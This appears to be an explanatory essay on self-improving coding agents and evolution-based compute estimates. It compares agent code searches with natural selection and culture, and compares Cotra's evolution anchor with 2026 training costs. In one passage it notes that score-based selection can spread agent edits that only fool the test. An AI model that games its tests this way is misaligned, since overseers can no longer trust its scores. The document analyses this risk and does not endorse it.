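A failed coding agent leaves a log that a model can read, so one failure may be enough to suggest the right change. For example, if an agent damaged a file while rewriting all of it to change one line, the model can identify the problem from the log and propose a tool for editing single lines.

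Selection contributed little information to the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench. The archive never held more than 42 agents, including the original. Choosing one of 42 supplies at most 5.4 bits, so choosing a parent for each of the 80 children, and then the winner, supplied less than 440 bits. That is about 55 characters of plain text, while a new editing tool takes many lines of code. Nearly all the information in the winning agent's code must have come from the original code, the model and the material the model read.

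Those few bits still mattered because about half of the children could no longer edit code, and the search had to discard them. A model can also misread a log, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it mistook the effects of its own faulty code for pointless repetition.

One advantage of natural selection is that it can act on very small effects, because it tests a variant on thousands of individuals in every generation for as long as the variant survives. In the models that Hledík and colleagues studied, selection begins to outweigh chance when a variant's advantage is roughly one divided by the population size, or 0.01% in a population of 10,000. By comparison, a code search that tests each agent on 60 tasks can't reliably detect an improvement of two percentage points.

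### Knowledge that people pass on

When a potter works out how to make stronger pots, her children and neighbors can learn the method by watching, but the discovery doesn't change the genes her children inherit. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that a basic limit restricts how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and that learning can overcome it. In his account, learning is also limited, because it too depends on how much there is to learn from the environment.

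Genetic change is much too slow to explain what people have achieved since they began farming about 12,000 years ago. That is only 480 generations. Worden's limit, with six children per pair, allows a gain of about 760 bits in that time, or less than 100 bytes. Even at 600 bits per generation, the total would be 36 kilobytes, or about 6,000 words of plain text. In the same period, people developed writing, mathematics and computers. Some genes changed, such as those that let many adults digest milk, but people did not need new genes to write software.

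*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an essay on a personal website, raises the related objection that Worden's and MacKay's limits apply only to "old-fashioned evolution by natural selection" and leave out what people inherit through culture.

Culture is therefore arguably the right comparison for agents that edit their own code. Such an agent edits its code in response to a particular failure, and its children inherit the improvement directly. In some systems, it can also learn from agents that aren't its ancestors. The model inside it stays fixed, much as human brains have changed little while tools and knowledge have improved. The agent's ideas also come largely from culture, since the model learned to program from code and text that people wrote.

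One reply is that directed edits still need selection, which can still spread edits that only fool the test. People also sometimes pass on practices without understanding why they work. Many people in the Amazon make bitter cassava safe to eat by grating, washing and boiling it over several days, and a cook can follow the recipe without knowing that the raw plant releases cyanide. Agents can likewise inherit code without any understanding of what it does, such as the rule in AIDE²'s best agent that never changed a choice in the held-out runs.

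The comparison with culture also leaves out that genetic evolution had to produce a brain capable of language and teaching before people could learn so much from one another. A search over an agent's code likewise starts with a model that somebody has already trained at great expense. People remember what they learn, but a frozen model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the harness stores it and puts it back in the prompt. Human culture also draws on millions of people with different experiences, whereas many of these searches get all their edits from one or two models, whose proposals tend to be similar.

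Culture is still a better guide than genetic evolution to how fast these searches can move, because they begin with knowledge that took people thousands of years to collect and can pass on an improvement within hours. Genetic evolution is more useful for understanding which edits spread once the search selects by score. Neither is a good guide to what happens when the model itself changes, because people have had to build their culture with much the same kind of brain for thousands of generations, while a developer can put a newly trained model into an old harness in an afternoon.

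## How much computation would it take to repeat what evolution did?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone designing it. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that people should be able to produce it too. If no better method worked, they could run an evolutionary search on a powerful enough computer. Estimates of the computing power needed differ by many orders of magnitude.

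### The argument from evolution

In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more strictly in 2010, using two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

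Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives two separate reasons for believing the second. One is that if a blind process found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be extremely hard to find, so engineers should find one by their own methods. This requires some confidence in engineers, which the argument itself doesn't justify. The other is that engineers could copy the process by running genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match natural selection. This requires an estimate of the computing power needed, which Bostrom repeated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

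Both versions also assume that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not an extraordinary piece of luck.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate adds up everything that animals' nervous systems have ever computed:

*total operations = animals alive at once × operations per second in each × seconds of evolution*

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used this formula in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra made several guesses at the computation required, combined them in a weighted average, and asked when that much would become available, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* explains. The guess based on evolution, called the evolution anchor, assumes that developers' methods are only about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra gave it 10% of the weight, according to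 *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022).

Cotra assumed about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, which appeared roughly 600 million years ago, and 10²¹ animals alive at a time. The typical animal was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ operations. By Cotra's figures, today's seven or eight billion people perform nearly as many operations per second as all the nematodes, but people have existed for too little of that time to add much to the total.

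Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, and multiplied the result by ten to allow for other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron for one second takes between about one and 10 billion operations, depending on how detailed the simulation has to be. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

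Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, but their own inputs imply a lower end of 10³⁴. Cotra's figure is a total number of operations. At the corrected speeds, the computer would perform between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the whole year, so Cotra's total is slightly below the bottom of the range.

Some inputs affect the total much more than others:

| Input | Range | Largest total divided by smallest |
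|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 600 million to 1 billion years | less than 2 |
| Number of nematodes alive at once | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 100 |
| Operations to simulate one neuron for a second | 1 to 10 billion | 10 billion |

The estimate depends most on how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 operations per second for each neuron. A standard model that reproduces a neuron's electrical behavior uses 1.2 million operations per second. Using that model for every nematode would raise the total from 10⁴¹ operations to about 4 × 10⁴⁵.

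The amount of computation also depends heavily on the starting point. If a search could begin with the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, it would take about 2 × 10³³ operations. This assumes a low estimate of 2.4 billion births in the human lineage since then, 30 years of life each, and Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain. The total is roughly 40 million times smaller than the full anchor, but someone would first have to provide an equivalent of that ancestor.

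A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years to perform 10⁴¹ operations, over 200,000 times the age of the universe. In 2012, the fastest machine performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times as fast every 6.7 years. Another century at that rate would bring the fastest machine to about 10³¹ operations a second, far below the speed that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs require.

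### The cost of a world

Animals' brains respond to their surroundings, so a computer that repeated evolution would have to simulate those surroundings as well as the brains. Sempere objects that Cotra's total leaves out the surroundings and may be too low by many orders of magnitude.

How much too low the estimate is depends on the world being simulated. The video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations a second, so running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds would add 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt that collects criticisms of Cotra's estimate, cites a figure of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

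One copy of Minecraft couldn't hold 10²¹ worms, though. If 1,000 animals shared each copy, simulating the world would take 500 million operations a second per animal, compared with the 10,000 that Cotra allows for each animal itself. The total would then be about 5 × 10⁴⁵ operations, almost all of them for simulating the world.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that a copy of nature is probably not the best place to evolve intelligence. Programs already learn in games and symbolic mathematics, environments that take little computation to run. A well-designed test of reasoning might also need fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. This is a good answer to the 10⁶⁰ figure, since few people would expect intelligence to depend on the position of every molecule. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the computation needed altogether, because nobody knows how simple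 a world can be and still produce general intelligence.

Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but their evolution could not run faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important steps of evolution this way might take millions of years.

### Natural selection wasn't aiming at intelligence

A directed search might need far less computation than evolution did, because most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. Much of it went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Larger brains also take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for reasoning directly, avoid mutations known to be harmful, and use tests that gradually get harder.

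Shulman and Bostrom think these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to choose between the figures. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶ operations, which is still far too many to be practical, while saving 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, which a computer performing a trillion operations a second could finish in about three hours. An estimate this uncertain can't show that an evolutionary search would be feasible, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings are large enough.

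### Was Earth lucky?

Human existence may be no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because of an observation selection effect. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

If only one Earth-like planet in a million produced intelligence, a computer would have to repeat the whole history about a million times on average, raising Cotra's total to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that selection effects could multiply the computation needed by up to a million. If the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no conceivable computer would be enough.

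Philosophers disagree about how to reason here. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers, or from some relevant group of them. Every evolved civilization would find that evolution produced its ancestors, so our finding the same favors neither scenario.

Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for theories with more observers. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there should be vastly more civilizations like ours, so the assumption favors that scenario by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one would not change the conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. It seems safer not to rest the argument on this assumption.

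The timing of evolution gives some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, and this evidence doesn't depend on the self-indication assumption. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it evolves in time on only a few planets, and a late arrival on those is unsurprising. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

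The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there could have been. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is

*(time taken / time available)ⁿ ≈ 0.8ⁿ*

With seven hard steps, about a fifth of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, about 1% would, and with 100, practically none. So human evolution probably did not depend on a long series of hard steps. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees. But the model can't show how hard any single step was, because a step with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the dates as well as a moderately unlikely one.

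### Intelligence in other animals

Observers should always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. Clever animals on other branches of the tree of life are therefore better evidence than humans are that intelligence evolves easily.

Memory, learning and tool use evolved separately in several lineages, so none of them can have required extraordinary luck once simple nervous systems existed. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket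 of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

That conclusion has limits. Octopus brains may work in a way that evolution couldn't extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat every human player without bringing us closer to a program that writes novels. These lineages also share whatever they inherited from their common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many forms, for example, but they all use proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. The lucky step may have been the nervous system, since Shulman and Bostrom count it among the features that evolved only once.

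There is also no second example of human-level intelligence. The final steps towards it may be hard to evolve, or the first species to reach it may just prevent others from doing so. People have driven many species to extinction and occupied the niche that another toolmaking species might have filled.

### What training a model costs

AI developers have built very capable models with far less computation than any of these totals. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Its source is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a December post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, which also includes data on how well the company's models predict text.

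A total of 10²⁶ operations is 10¹⁵ times smaller than the evolution anchor. By Cotra's figures, the world's animals together perform that many operations every ten seconds, while one human brain would take about 3,200 years.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, the total includes the later stage in which models practice tasks for rewards. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. The figure covers only the training of each model, not the experiments the company ran to learn how to train it. But even if all of that came to a thousand times the figure, the anchor would still be 10¹² times larger.

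Part of the reduction in computation comes from how training works. A blind search runs a network and gets one score, whereas training uses calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a network with a billion weights, this gives a billion numbers, each showing how to adjust one weight, for about three times the computation needed to run the network once.

The other part comes from the training data. Language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so training uses the results of evolution without repeating it, much as a student can copy out in ten minutes a proof that took ten years to find.

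Kaplan's figure therefore shows that developers did not need a blind search to build very capable AI. Nobody has run a blind search on anything like this scale, so we still don't know how much computation one would take. Cotra's arithmetic could be correct even though the anchor's assumption that developers' methods would be no better than natural selection has turned out to be far too pessimistic.

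The objection about luck also matters less for AI than it once seemed to, because models can be trained on books that intelligent beings have already written. This holds even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

### What a code search inherits

A search over an agent's code begins after all this work is done. In *Hyperagents*, 100 rounds on paper prediction and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, the search takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, several million times fewer than 10²⁶.

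| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| All animal nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra's estimate) | 10⁴¹ |
| Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ each |
| 100 rounds of a code search, under the assumptions above | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The frozen model contains knowledge of programming languages, error messages and the tools that human programmers have found useful. With that knowledge, even the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple first agent could fix some bugs. AutoML-Zero had no such model, so it had to rediscover techniques that a language model can write on request.

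The price of a search leaves out most of this inheritance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's model fees paid for using trained models, whose developers spread the cost of training over all their customers. The fees also don't account for the evolution of the people who wrote the training text. Comparing a two-week search with 600 million years of natural selection therefore mostly measures the difference in starting points. Comparing the methods themselves would require starting both without a trained model, but a code search needs one to write its edits.
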